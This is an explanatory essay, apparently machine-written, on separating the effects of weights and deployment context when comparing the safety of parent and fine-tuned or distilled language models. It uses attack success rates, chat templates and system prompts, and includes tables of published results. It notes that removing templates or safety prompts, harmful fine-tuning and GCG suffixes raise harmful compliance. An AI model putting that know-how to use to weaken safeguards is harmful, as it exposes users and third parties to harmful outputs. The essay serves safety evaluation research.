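# Separating inherited dispositions from deployment context when comparing parent and derivative AI models

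## What changes between a parent model and a derivative besides the weights?

A derivative is a model that starts from the weights of another model, its parent. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Many developers publish them for anyone to download and alter. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as medical questions with their answers. Distillation trains a model on answers from another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, for example, started with the weights of a Qwen model and learned from text that DeepSeek R1 wrote, so its parent is the Qwen model. Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic. Conversion rewrites the weights in another file format, often with fewer bits per number so that the model fits on a laptop.

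Derivatives often look less safe than their parents. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful data. The models fulfilled between 0.3 and 9 percent of harmful test requests before this training and more than 96 percent after it. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness scores in several categories, though by less. But a model's output also depends on its deployment context, which is everything that shapes the output besides the weights and the user's request. A derivative seldom runs in the same context as its parent.

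### How a safety score comes about

Alignment training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests or give a safe and constructive answer instead. Testers check how well it worked by giving the model a set of harmful requests and having a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each answer fulfils the request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the judge marks as fulfilled, so a lower ASR is safer.

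*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, a public set, supplied 520 direct instructions to do something harmful. DirectHarm4, written for the paper, added 400 more in four categories that fine-tuned models had tended to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (very harmful), and the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of answers graded 5. With a plain chat template, Meta's Llama 2-Chat had an ASR of 2.75 percent on DirectHarm4, or 11 answers out of 400. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, its ASR with the same template was 11 percent, or about 44 answers.

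These numbers depend on the grading rule. An answer that earns a 4 counts as safe here, so a tester who counted a 4 as unsafe would report a higher ASR for the same answers. The judge is also given only the text. If a faulty setup makes a model produce gibberish, the judge will mark it as harmless, and the ASR will fall just as it would for a model that refuses.

### From the typed request to the answer

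A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and a text. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, however, every chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that text is split into. A chat template, a short script that normally comes with the model, therefore turns the list into one string. It adds control tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. Many templates also end the string with the marker that opens an assistant message, because without it a model may continue writing the user's question.

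The table shows one request in three forms. The two chat forms follow the template for Llama 3.2, another Meta model, in the *Modelfile Reference* for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Words in italics stand for control tokens. A header is a role name between two control tokens, followed by a blank line.

| Form | The string that the model continues |
|---|---|
| Bare text | How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? |
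| Chat format | *user header* How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? *end of turn* *assistant header* |
| Chat format with a system prompt | *system header* You are a careful assistant. Do not help with crimes. *end of turn* *user header* How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? *end of turn* *assistant header* |

The question is the same in all three rows, but the model receives a different input in each, and only the chat forms resemble the material on which it learned to refuse. Lyu and colleagues similarly point out that Llama 2-Chat needs its instruction markers to follow instructions rather than freely continue the text.

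Models derived from the same parent can use incompatible chat formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from the Mistral-7B base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a marker before and after each user message but none before assistant messages, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

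The last row of the table contains a system prompt, the instructions that whoever runs the model places before the user's message. It can contain much of a model's safety policy. Lyu and colleagues note that Meta ran all the evaluations in its Llama 2-Chat report with a safety prompt that begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". A person who downloads those weights and leaves out the prompt is running a setup that Meta did not test in that report.

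Leaving the system field empty does not always remove the system prompt, because some templates supply one. The Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct template, printed in the guide *Chat Templates*, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." if the conversation does not open with a system message. The Llama 3.2 template from Ollama inserts nothing. Two testers who both report "no system prompt" may therefore have sent different prompts. Templates can also call a function that returns the current date, which system messages often need, according to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*. If the template inserts the date, the same test gives the model a different prompt each day.

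The inference stack is the software, numerical precision and hardware that compute the model's output from the finished string. Its central piece is the inference engine, a program that loads the weights and generates text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 such engines in January 2026. For each position in the answer, the engine calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Engines round and order their arithmetic differently, so identical weights can yield slightly different logits. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different token early on can lead to a different answer.

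The sampling settings then decide how the program picks a token from those scores. The main one is temperature, $T$. If token $i$ has the logit $z_i$, the program gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws at random. Take a case with only two candidates for the first word, one that starts a refusal, with a logit of 2, and one that starts a compliant answer, with a logit of 0. At temperature 1 the compliant word comes up 12 percent of the time, and at 0.5 just under 2 percent. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, so the compliant word never appears. Other settings trim the list of candidates. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to *p*, and min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leader's. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens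 that have appeared recently.

### Where the settings are, and how they get lost

No single file holds all of this. Hugging Face's Transformers library saves the chat template next to the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), in a file called chat_template.jinja. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, the template for a model that a customer imports into Amazon's cloud can be in that file, a JSON equivalent or an entry in the tokenizer's configuration. A file in the GGUF format, which many local programs use, can carry the template in its metadata. Ollama uses its own settings file, the Modelfile, which has separate entries for the template, the system message and the sampling settings.

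A model's makers can publish recommended sampling settings in a file called generation_config.json, but whether they are used depends on the program running the model. vLLM, a widely used engine for servers, applies the file by default in the version described in its *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation. The script in vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, which runs the engine without a server, has to request the file explicitly. Local programs have their own defaults. Ollama lists a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9. Debian's August 2026 manual page for *llama-server*, the llama.cpp engine's server, lists the same temperature and top-k but a top-p of 0.95, and adds a min-p of 0.05.

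Because the settings are scattered like this, a derivative can lose some of them at every step between training and use. The simplest loss happens when a developer uploads the new weights without a chat template. vLLM's *Online Serving* notes that some models trained for chat come without one, and that the server returns an error for every chat request to them. That error makes the loss visible, but older versions of Transformers silently used a default template for the model's class, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*. A tester who gets the vLLM error can still get answers through its text completion endpoint, which needs no template, but the model will be responding to text without chat formatting.

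Fine-tuning can replace a model's prompt format. Lyu and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned and tested Llama 2-Chat with the Alpaca model's template, which lacks Llama's instruction markers. Conversion tools can then pass on the new format. Unsloth's *Saving to Ollama* describes a tool that automatically writes the template from the fine-tuning run into the Modelfile. This is sensible because it keeps the derivative in the format of its latest training, but the parent and derivative then have different native formats.

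Conversion causes more problems when two copies of the template exist. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a participant examined a converted version of Google's Gemma 4 that misbehaved in Ollama. The GGUF file contained one template, but the registry Ollama fetched the model from served a different, simplified one. Ollama's official version of Gemma 4 did not have the fault, and the participant concluded that the template was the cause, not the compressed weights. One thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how easily someone could have mistaken the fault for damage to the weights.

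Sometimes the person converting a model does not know which template is right. In *Guidance Needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer fine-tuning the open model GPT-OSS 20B asks whether to modify its default template for Ollama. There are many ways to make a mistake, because that template has a special role for developers and separate channels for the model's reasoning.

Software may download compressed weights without the user asking for them. When given only a repository's name, llama-server downloads the Q4_K_M version if there is one. This version stores most weights in roughly four bits each, so comparing it with a 16-bit parent measures the combined effects of fine-tuning and compression.

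Even a complete set of files does not determine what the engine does. Pape and colleagues supplied the finished string themselves and set Ollama to use it unchanged, but Ollama still added an extra start-of-text token at the front. They also found a repetition penalty of 1.1 that nobody had set. An older copy of Ollama's documentation gives 1.1 as the default, while the current *Modelfile Reference* gives 1.0, which switches the penalty off, so the date of a test can matter as much as the program used. Users also copy such values from each other. A reply in the forum thread *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?* recommends a starter Modelfile with a penalty of 1.1 and a generic system message, so pasting it in changes two parts of the context.

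Readers of published results often cannot check any of this. Among 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally, Pape and colleagues found 2,257 with no link to code. Only 36 percent of those 2,257 papers named the engine.

### Two differences in one number

A hypothetical case shows how deployment differences can affect a comparison. A company offers a chat model through its own interface, which applies the correct template, a system prompt with safety instructions and a low temperature. A tester sends it 400 harmful requests, and the judge marks 8 answers as fulfilling the request, an attack success rate (ASR) of 2 percent. The company has also published the weights, which a hobbyist fine-tunes on cooking recipes, converts to GGUF and uploads without a template. The tester sends the same requests to this derivative in a local program that passes on only the text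 of each request and uses a temperature of 0.8. The judge marks 56 answers as fulfilling the request, an ASR of 14 percent.

The 12-point gap between the scores is the as-shipped difference, which is the gap between the two models when each runs in its usual context. It is real for anyone who uses the derivative that way. But the derivative differed from its parent in both weights and context, and the tester has no score that varies only one of them. To separate the two, the tester would need to run the parent's published weights in the same local program, with the same bare text and temperature. The original scores are consistent with any result from that test. If the parent's attack success rate there is 2 percent, the difference in weights accounts for the whole gap. If it is 13 percent, the weights account for one point. If it is 20 percent, the derivative is the safer model in that setting.

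## What does it mean to say that a safety trait was inherited?

Running both models from the cooking example in both setups would give four scores, enough to define every effect a comparison might estimate. A derivative can behave just like its parent in one context and much worse in another, so whether it inherited the parent's safety depends on the context of the test.

### Safety as a function of context

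Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable traits, though people often talk about safety as if it were one. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes a sceptical view, based on questionnaires and behavioural tasks given to dozens of models. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, are more optimistic. They model a propensity, such as risk aversion, as a position on a scale that nobody can observe directly, and they give each test question a band of positions in which a model is likely to answer well. One question offers $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 or a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, so very cautious and very reckless models both tend to choose wrongly.

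Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed six families of models in either direction along the scale and measured how far each one moved. Positions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, which is evidence that the scale measures something real. But a model's position also depends on its prompt. They also criticise the usual practice of summarising a propensity as one overall rate, because such a rate (the ASR is one) depends on the mix of situations in the test.

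A comparison of parent and derivative only needs to treat a disposition as a function from contexts to response probabilities, so it can leave open the question of hidden traits. Let $Y(w, c)$ be the probability, in percent, that a model with weights $w$ running in deployment context $c$ fulfils a request drawn at random from a fixed set of harmful requests, as scored by a fixed judge. The ASR from a test estimates $Y(w, c)$ for one pair of weights and context. The disposition that belongs to the weights is the function that gives $Y(w, c)$ for every context $c$.

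Geneticists have long used the same idea. An organism's "norm of reaction" is their term for the table that gives its traits for every combination of genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that this table is what genetics should study.

$Y$ averages over requests, so two models can each fulfil 12 out of 100 requests without fulfilling any of the same ones. Equal scores therefore support the claim that a derivative is about as safe as its parent, but showing that it has the same weak spots requires comparing the two models request by request.

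### Four effects in formulas

Write $w_P$ and $w_D$ for the weights of parent and derivative, and $c_P$ and $c_D$ for the contexts in which each usually runs. The weights effect is the difference between the two models in the same context:

$$\Delta_W(c) = Y(w_D, c) - Y(w_P, c)$$

The context effect is the change in one model's score when it moves from the parent's context to the derivative's:

$$\Delta_C(w) = Y(w, c_D) - Y(w, c_P)$$

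The as-shipped difference compares each model in its own context:

$$S = Y(w_D, c_D) - Y(w_P, c_P)$$

The interaction is the amount by which the weights effect differs between the two contexts:

$$I = \Delta_W(c_D) - \Delta_W(c_P)$$

With ASR as the score, a positive weights effect means the derivative is less safe. Regrouping the four terms of the interaction shows that $I$ also equals $\Delta_C(w_D) - \Delta_C(w_P)$. So if the context changes the size of the weights effect, the weights change the size of the context effect by the same amount.

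Anyone who wants to divide the as-shipped difference between weights and context can go from the parent's usual setup to the derivative's in two steps. Changing the weights before the context gives one split, and changing the context before the weights gives another:

$$S = \Delta_W(c_P) + \Delta_C(w_D)$$

$$S = \Delta_C(w_P) + \Delta_W(c_D)$$

A three-part split keeps the interaction separate:

$$S = \Delta_W(c_P) + \Delta_C(w_P) + I$$

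Economists face this choice when they use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, their standard tool for dividing a wage gap between two groups into a part that comes from differences in, say, schooling and a part that does not. In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) sets out all three splits and points out that each two-part version assigns the whole interaction to one of the factors. In the formulas above, the interaction goes to whichever factor changes last.

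In this notation, a derivative has inherited its parent's level of safety in context $c$ if $\Delta_W(c)$ is close to zero. It has inherited the whole disposition only if that is true in every context. The definition also covers bad behaviour. If the parent fulfils many harmful requests whenever its template is missing, a derivative that does the same has inherited that weakness.

### A worked example with four scores

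*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) reports all four scores for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct before and after distillation on harmless instructions. The parent here is the version before distillation, not the larger Llama model that served as the teacher. The harmful requests are 1,600 prompts based on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours, with five prompts for each of 320 behaviours. The chat format is Llama's own template. The plain format puts the request under the heading "Instruction" and leaves out all control tokens. This derivative's distillation used the chat format.

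| ASR in percent | Chat format | Plain format | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12.18 | 35.44 | +23.26 |
| Derivative | 39.75 | 42.56 | +2.81 |
| Weights effect | +27.57 | +7.12 | Interaction: −20.45 |

Suppose someone uploads the derivative without its template, and a tester compares it in plain format with the parent in chat format. The derivative gets 42.56 and the parent 12.18, a gap of 30.38 points. There are two correct ways to divide this gap between context and weights, both using the same four results (each model in each format). Changing the context first attributes 23.26 points to the context and 7.12, or 23 percent of the gap, to the weights. Changing the weights first attributes 2.81 points to the context and 27.57, or 91 percent, to the weights.

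They disagree because either change alone causes most of the increase. Dropping the template raises the parent's score from about 12 percent to 35. Distillation raises it to 40 even with the template in place, and the two changes together raise it to only 43. From there, restoring the template lowers the derivative's score by less than 3 points, and returning to the parent's weights without the template lowers it by about 7. A developer who tried only one of these repairs might conclude that it had addressed a minor cause, although both are needed to get back to 12 percent.

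On SORRY-Bench, which uses a different set of harmful requests and its own judge, the interaction for the same two models has the opposite sign. The weights effect is 4.14 points in chat format and 19.24 in plain format, so either repair would remove most of the gap. An interaction therefore depends on the test as well as on the two models and two contexts being compared.

The HarmBench interaction is 20 points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. If all 1,600 answers are independent, its standard error is about 2.3 points. The five prompts for each behaviour may well succeed or fail together, but even if they always did, the standard error would be about 5 points. Neither figure accounts for how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the distillation.

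### Would another scale remove the interaction?

Some interactions exist only because of the unit of measurement. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's ASR from 1 to 2 percent in one context and from 10 to 18.3 percent in another. The weights effect is 1 point in the first context and 8.3 in the second, but the odds of a harmful answer roughly double in both. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) gives definitions for dividing effects measured as differences, ratios and odds ratios. Researchers who find an interaction in percentage points should therefore check at least one other scale.

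The log-odds of a probability $p$, defined as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are a natural choice. In the earlier example with two candidates for the first word, the log-odds of the compliant word at temperature 1 are its logit minus the other word's logit. If training raised the compliant word's logit by the same amount in every context, its log-odds would rise equally in every context, while its percentages would rise by different amounts. The equal rise in log-odds holds only roughly for an average over many requests.

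In the Llama example, distillation multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 4.8 in chat format (a weights effect of 1.56 in log-odds) and by 1.3 in plain format (0.30). The effect of the weights therefore still depends on the format when measured in log-odds, and their share of the gap still ranges from 18 to 93 percent, depending on whether the weights or the format is changed first.

Budathoki and colleagues also distilled a student in the plain format. Its ASR is 29.81 percent in chat format, a weights effect of +17.63 points, and 33.31 percent in plain format, a weights effect of −2.13 points. This change of sign cannot be an artefact of the scale, because any scale that keeps the scores in order would still put the student above its parent in chat format and below it in plain format.

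The negative value may be noise. It amounts to 34 answers out of 1,600, and its standard error is about 1.7 points even if all answers are independent. A cautious reading is that this student was about as safe as its parent in plain format and clearly less safe in chat format. That would still be an interaction on any scale, since two equal scores stay equal when the unit changes. A tester who used only the plain format would then have reported that the student fully inherited its parent's level of safety.

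### Why there is no single inherited share

The percentage of a safety gap that the derivative's weights account for is well defined only if weights and context don't interact, which means that the score is a sum of one term for the weights and one for the context, $Y(w,c) = a(w) + b(c)$. Lewontin illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Naszodi's example is instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so the credit each gets for the drink would depend on which was added last.

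Real models sometimes come close to the additive case. For the Gemma model that Budathoki and colleagues distilled in chat format, the weights effect on HarmBench is 8.00 points with the template and 9.81 without it. The weights' share of the gap is therefore 50 or 61 percent, depending on whether the weights or the template is changed first, and it would be reasonable to say that the weights account for somewhat more than half of the gap. The corresponding range for Llama, 23 to 91 percent, is too wide for a similar summary.

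Some researchers assign the interaction between model and context by convention. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models on medical tasks under five agent harnesses, the programs that control what a model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. They divided the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and repeated runs. Their "harness share" combines the harness and interaction parts and makes up about a quarter of the variation. Someone interested in models could equally define a "model share" that includes the interaction, and the two shares would then count it twice. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the interaction separately, and they treat a score as a property of the model and harness together.

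Another convention, based on the Shapley value from game theory, is to average the results of the two orders. For the Llama student distilled in chat format, this average assigns 17.35 of the 30.38 points, or 57 percent, to the weights. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, argue against such averaging because the two orders can give results with opposite signs. In one example, mortality in intensive care was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality when women were the reference group but lowered it by 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

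Such reversals were common in Quintero and colleagues' data. At least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 patient subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were significant at the 5 percent level, so many may be noise, but reversals occurred with every type of model the researchers tried.

The Llama student distilled in plain format has the same problem. Its plain-format score is 21.13 points above the parent's chat-format score, and the weights account for either 83 percent or minus 10 percent of that gap, depending on whether the weights or the format is changed first. The average, 37 percent, hides the fact that the new weights appear to make the model less safe in only one of the two orders. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both orders. With only two models and two contexts, a report can print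 all four scores, and readers can then calculate any split they want.

### What an average over contexts can do

A less arbitrary summary starts from the contexts in which people actually run the model. If a share $q(c)$ of use takes place in context $c$, the average weights effect is

$$\bar{\Delta}_W = \sum_c q(c)\,\Delta_W(c)$$

This number is the change in the rate of harmful answers if everyone replaced the parent's weights with the derivative's and changed nothing else, provided that harmful requests arrive in the same proportions. For the student distilled in chat format, it is 25.5 points if 90 percent of use is in chat format and 9.2 points if 10 percent is. For the student distilled in plain format, it is positive as long as chat format makes up more than about 11 percent of use.

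The average is therefore informative only if the distribution of environments used to compute it is appropriate. Lewontin made this point with two genotypes whose norms of reaction cross. Averaged over all temperatures, they do equally well, but in a population that lives mostly in the cold, one is consistently superior and genes appear to matter a great deal. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of his argument, lists three distributions that a researcher might use: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, and one that records the environments in which the population actually lives. For language models, the third would usually be the most informative, but nobody outside a hosting company can observe it, and people who download weights can run them however they like.

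An average effect can also be close to zero when the individual effects are large. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that split up or repeat a model's work. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A scaffold that divides the question among several calls to the model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The overall share was nearly the same for the models alone (33.8 percent) as across all four setups (34.5 percent). Gringras concludes that testers need to check every configuration separately.

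Averaging over contexts does not give a single inherited share either, because parent and derivative usually have different distributions of use. Suppose that 95 percent of the parent's use is in chat format, but only half of the use is in that format for the derivative that was distilled in it. The average rates of harmful answers would be 13.3 percent for the parent and 41.2 percent for the derivative. The difference in model weights would account for 95 percent of this gap if the parent's mix of contexts is the reference, but only 62 percent if the derivative's mix is used instead.

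### Is a shipped template a confounder or a consequence?

So far we have treated the template as something a tester can switch on and off. In practice it often comes with the derivative, and people disagree about whether a comparison should remove its influence.

On one view, the template is a confounder, a factor that differs between the two models and affects their scores but is not part of what the tester wants to measure. Budathoki and colleagues take this view in their main experiment. They test every model in the standard chat template, including those distilled without it, so they can attribute any difference in safety to training rather than to the test format. The Gemma 4 case from the Ollama forum, in which a registry served the wrong template, also supports this view.

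The opposing view treats the template as a consequence of making the derivative. A developer who fine-tunes in a new format and exports the model with Unsloth's tool also ships that format. Users will then run the new weights with the new template, so a test in the parent's template would measure a combination that few of them use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a similar case in genetics, where plants have genes that make them grow large and also help them reach richer soil, for instance by growing their roots. The soil is part of the environment, but the plants reach it because of their genes.

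Whether the template change counts as an effect of the derivation depends on what caused it. If the fine-tuning run produced the new template, the template lies on a causal path from the derivation to the safety score, and statisticians would call it a mediator. If an uploader forgot a file or a tester picked a different program, the derivation did not cause the change and should not be credited with its effect. The four scores look the same in both cases, so a tester has to check the files and their history to tell which happened.

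Mediation analysis has names for these quantities. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) distinguishes controlled direct effects, one for each value at which the mediator can be fixed, from the two natural direct effects, which hold the mediator at the value it would have had with or without the treatment. If the derivation is the treatment and the context is the mediator, the weights effect $\Delta_W(c)$ is a controlled direct effect for any context $c$. The natural direct effects are $\Delta_W(c_P)$ and $\Delta_W(c_D)$. Each pairs with a context effect to give the as-shipped difference, which is the total effect of the derivation. These pairs are the two orders from the worked example.

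The question can determine which order to use. For a programme that prepares pupils for college, *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) matches one order to the question of whether the programme has an indirect effect through the mediator, and the other to whether it has a direct effect. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, recommends controlled effects for policy decisions and natural effects for understanding a mechanism. A company that runs all its models behind one fixed template faces a policy decision. Because it can impose the template, it needs the weights effect in that template and has little need to know how the derivative's own template changed.

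The table lists what different people need to know.

| Who | Decision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the derivative | Whether to change the training data or method | Weights effect in the context planned for release |
| User choosing between two downloads | Which model to run as it comes | As-shipped difference |
| Hosting company with its own template | Whether to offer the derivative | Weights effect and the derivative's score in the company's context |
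| Assessor worried about misuse of open weights | Whether publishing the derivative adds risk | Each model's highest score in any context a misuser could set up |
| Investigator after an incident | Which change to reverse | All four scores |

These quantities can lead to different decisions about the same model. For the student distilled in chat format, the developer would see a 27.57-point rise in the HarmBench score, which is a good reason to change the training. The assessor would compare the highest scores, 42.56 for the derivative and 35.44 for the parent, and find a difference of 7.12 points. This difference is smaller because anyone willing to remove the template could already get harmful answers from the parent about a third of the time.

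The choice of context can favour one model, so testing both in the same template is not a neutral way to settle the dispute. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. Researchers therefore need to name the shared context when they publish a weights effect, and both models' contexts when they publish an as-shipped difference.

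## How much do the chat template and system prompt change measured safety?

Lyu and colleagues raised this question in 2024, when developers commonly trained and tested a fine-tuned model in the same template. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in five templates and tested each derivative in all five. Two templates are plain text: minimal text puts the request after the word "Question", and Alpaca text introduces the task in a sentence and adds the headings "Instruction" and "Response". The chat versions of these two, minimal chat and Alpaca chat, put much the same wording between Llama's instruction markers. The fifth template is minimal chat with Meta's safety prompt in front.

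The scores below are attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, on the 400 direct requests in DirectHarm4. The derivatives' scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Trained in | Tested in minimal text | Alpaca text | Minimal chat | Alpaca chat | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, no fine-tuning | 11.75 | 16.25 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Minimal text | 40.08 | 29.50 | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
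| Alpaca text | 17.17 | 57.50 | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Minimal chat | 34.08 | 33.50 | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |

The scores in the first row all come from the same weights, yet they range from 0 to 16.25 percent. That range is about twice the 8.25 points that mathematics training added in minimal chat. A tester who ran the parent in minimal chat and an exact copy in Alpaca text would conclude that the copy was 13.5 points less safe.

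Fine-tuning reduced safety most when the test used the same format as the training. In Alpaca text, the derivative trained in that format scored 57.50 percent, while the other two scored 29.50 and 33.50. Lyu and colleagues also trained a model in Alpaca chat, which scored 46.42 percent in that format, and a model with the safety prompt, which scored 18.08 percent with that prompt. The model trained with the safety prompt scored only 6.83 percent in minimal chat, so removing the prompt made it safer. Its training had paired the safety prompt only with helpful answers to mathematics problems. Lyu and colleagues suspected beforehand that if harmless examples make a model more compliant, the effect would be strongest when the test resembles the training. They add that nobody yet understands the mechanism well.

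### What a restored safety prompt can hide

They use this pattern to recommend "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which means fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model goes into use. The derivative trained in minimal chat solves 33.39 percent of the mathematics problems when tested in that format and 30.00 percent with the safety prompt, compared with 20.32 percent for the parent in minimal chat. Using the safety prompt in training as well as testing raises the derivative's score to 33.51 percent, but it also raises the ASR from 1.08 to 18.08. A company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the template gives up little by following the advice.

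Testing with the safety prompt is a poor way to find out whether training changed the weights. With that prompt, the parent scores 0.00 percent and the derivative 1.08 percent. Even that small gap is uncertain, because other tables in the same paper put the parent at 0.75 percent, or 3 answers out of 400. The gap is wider in minimal chat, where the parent scores 2.75 percent and the derivative 11.00, and in Alpaca text, where they score 16.25 and 33.50. Someone who tested only with the safety prompt would report that the derivative had inherited its parent's safety, but anyone who downloaded the weights could undo that result by deleting the prompt.

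Even with the safety prompt, the derivative complied with harder harmful requests more often than the parent. Lyu and colleagues also ran GCG, an automated attack that appends a computed string of tokens to the request. With the safety prompt, the attack succeeded on 2 percent of requests to the parent and 15 percent of those to the derivative. They also wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful demand. With the safety prompt, the parent fulfilled none of these and the derivative fulfilled 5, though this result comes from a single training run. The safety prompt had therefore hidden most of the change on direct requests without removing it from the weights.

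How much a safety prompt changes measured safety depends on the model and the training data. The derivatives in the next table were all trained with the minimal chat template. OpenOrca is a large set of general questions with answers from OpenAI's models. Only the first row averages several training runs.

| Parent and training data | Minimal chat: parent | Minimal chat: derivative | Safety prompt: parent | Safety prompt: derivative |
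|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, mathematics | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, OpenOrca | 2.75 | 36.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 50.00 | 77.25 | 4.50 | 19.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 27.25 | 22.75 | 0.75 | 4.50 |

For the OpenOrca derivative, the prompt shrinks the weights effect from 33.5 points to less than 2. Training multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 20 without the prompt and by 3.4 with it, so the effect also shrinks in odds, and the choice of scale does not explain the drop. For Mistral, the weights effect drops from 27 to 14.5 points, but the increase in odds is larger with the prompt (a factor of 5.0) than without it (3.4). The gap in points shrinks mostly because the parent's score starts lower with the prompt.

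GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the opposite pattern. In minimal chat, its derivative scores 4.5 points safer than the parent, with a standard error of about 3, so a tester would report no loss of safety. With the safety prompt, the parent gives 3 harmful answers out of 400 and the derivative gives 18, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The parent already complied so often in minimal chat that it had little refusal left to lose, so the loss appeared only with the safety prompt. Testers therefore cannot assume that leaving out the safety prompt makes the test stricter.

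### Default prompts that developers removed or changed

Developers sometimes change a default prompt after release. According to Lyu and colleagues, Meta's official code for Llama 2-Chat first used the safety prompt by default, but a later update removed it, accepting some loss of safety so that the model would refuse fewer harmless questions. Judging roughly from the grid, removing the prompt would raise the parent's ASR on DirectHarm4 by 2 or 3 points and the OpenOrca derivative's from 2.50 to 36.25. Two testers who used the official defaults, one before the update and one after it, could therefore disagree about whether that derivative was safe.

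Mistral's safety prompt is off by default, but users can switch it on with a single option. The tokenizer of two MPT chat models from MosaicML inserts a default prompt whenever the user supplies none. Meta built part of a safety prompt's effect into the weights of Llama 2-Chat by having the model write safe answers with the prompt and then training it to give those answers without it. That may be one reason Llama 2-Chat scores 2.75 percent in minimal chat while Mistral 7B Instruct scores 50 percent.

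*Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's guidance for Llama 4, presents its recommended prompt as a way to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt tells the model to be companionable and to follow the user's intent. A tester who adds a recommended prompt assuming that it makes any model more cautious could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect.

Chat templates can also change without notice to the user. In the Hugging Face thread *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared two versions of one model's template and found that the newer one adds a system message with the knowledge cutoff and the current date. Another participant complained that this implicit prefix was causing "massive headaches". The added date may or may not affect refusals, but scores from before and after such an update come from different contexts,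 even if the tester changed nothing.

### Newer models that reason before answering

Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the chat template from three 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on examples of safe answers, so the derivative should be the safer model. Their three sets of malicious requests include disguised requests and some from real conversations. They report the percentage of requests that each model withstood, which the table subtracts from 100 to give an ASR and averages across the three sets.

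| Model | Parent, with template | Parent, without | Safety-trained, with template | Safety-trained, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 43.0 | 5.2 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 53.6 | 54.8 | 9.8 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 39.1 | 37.8 | 4.6 | 12.2 |

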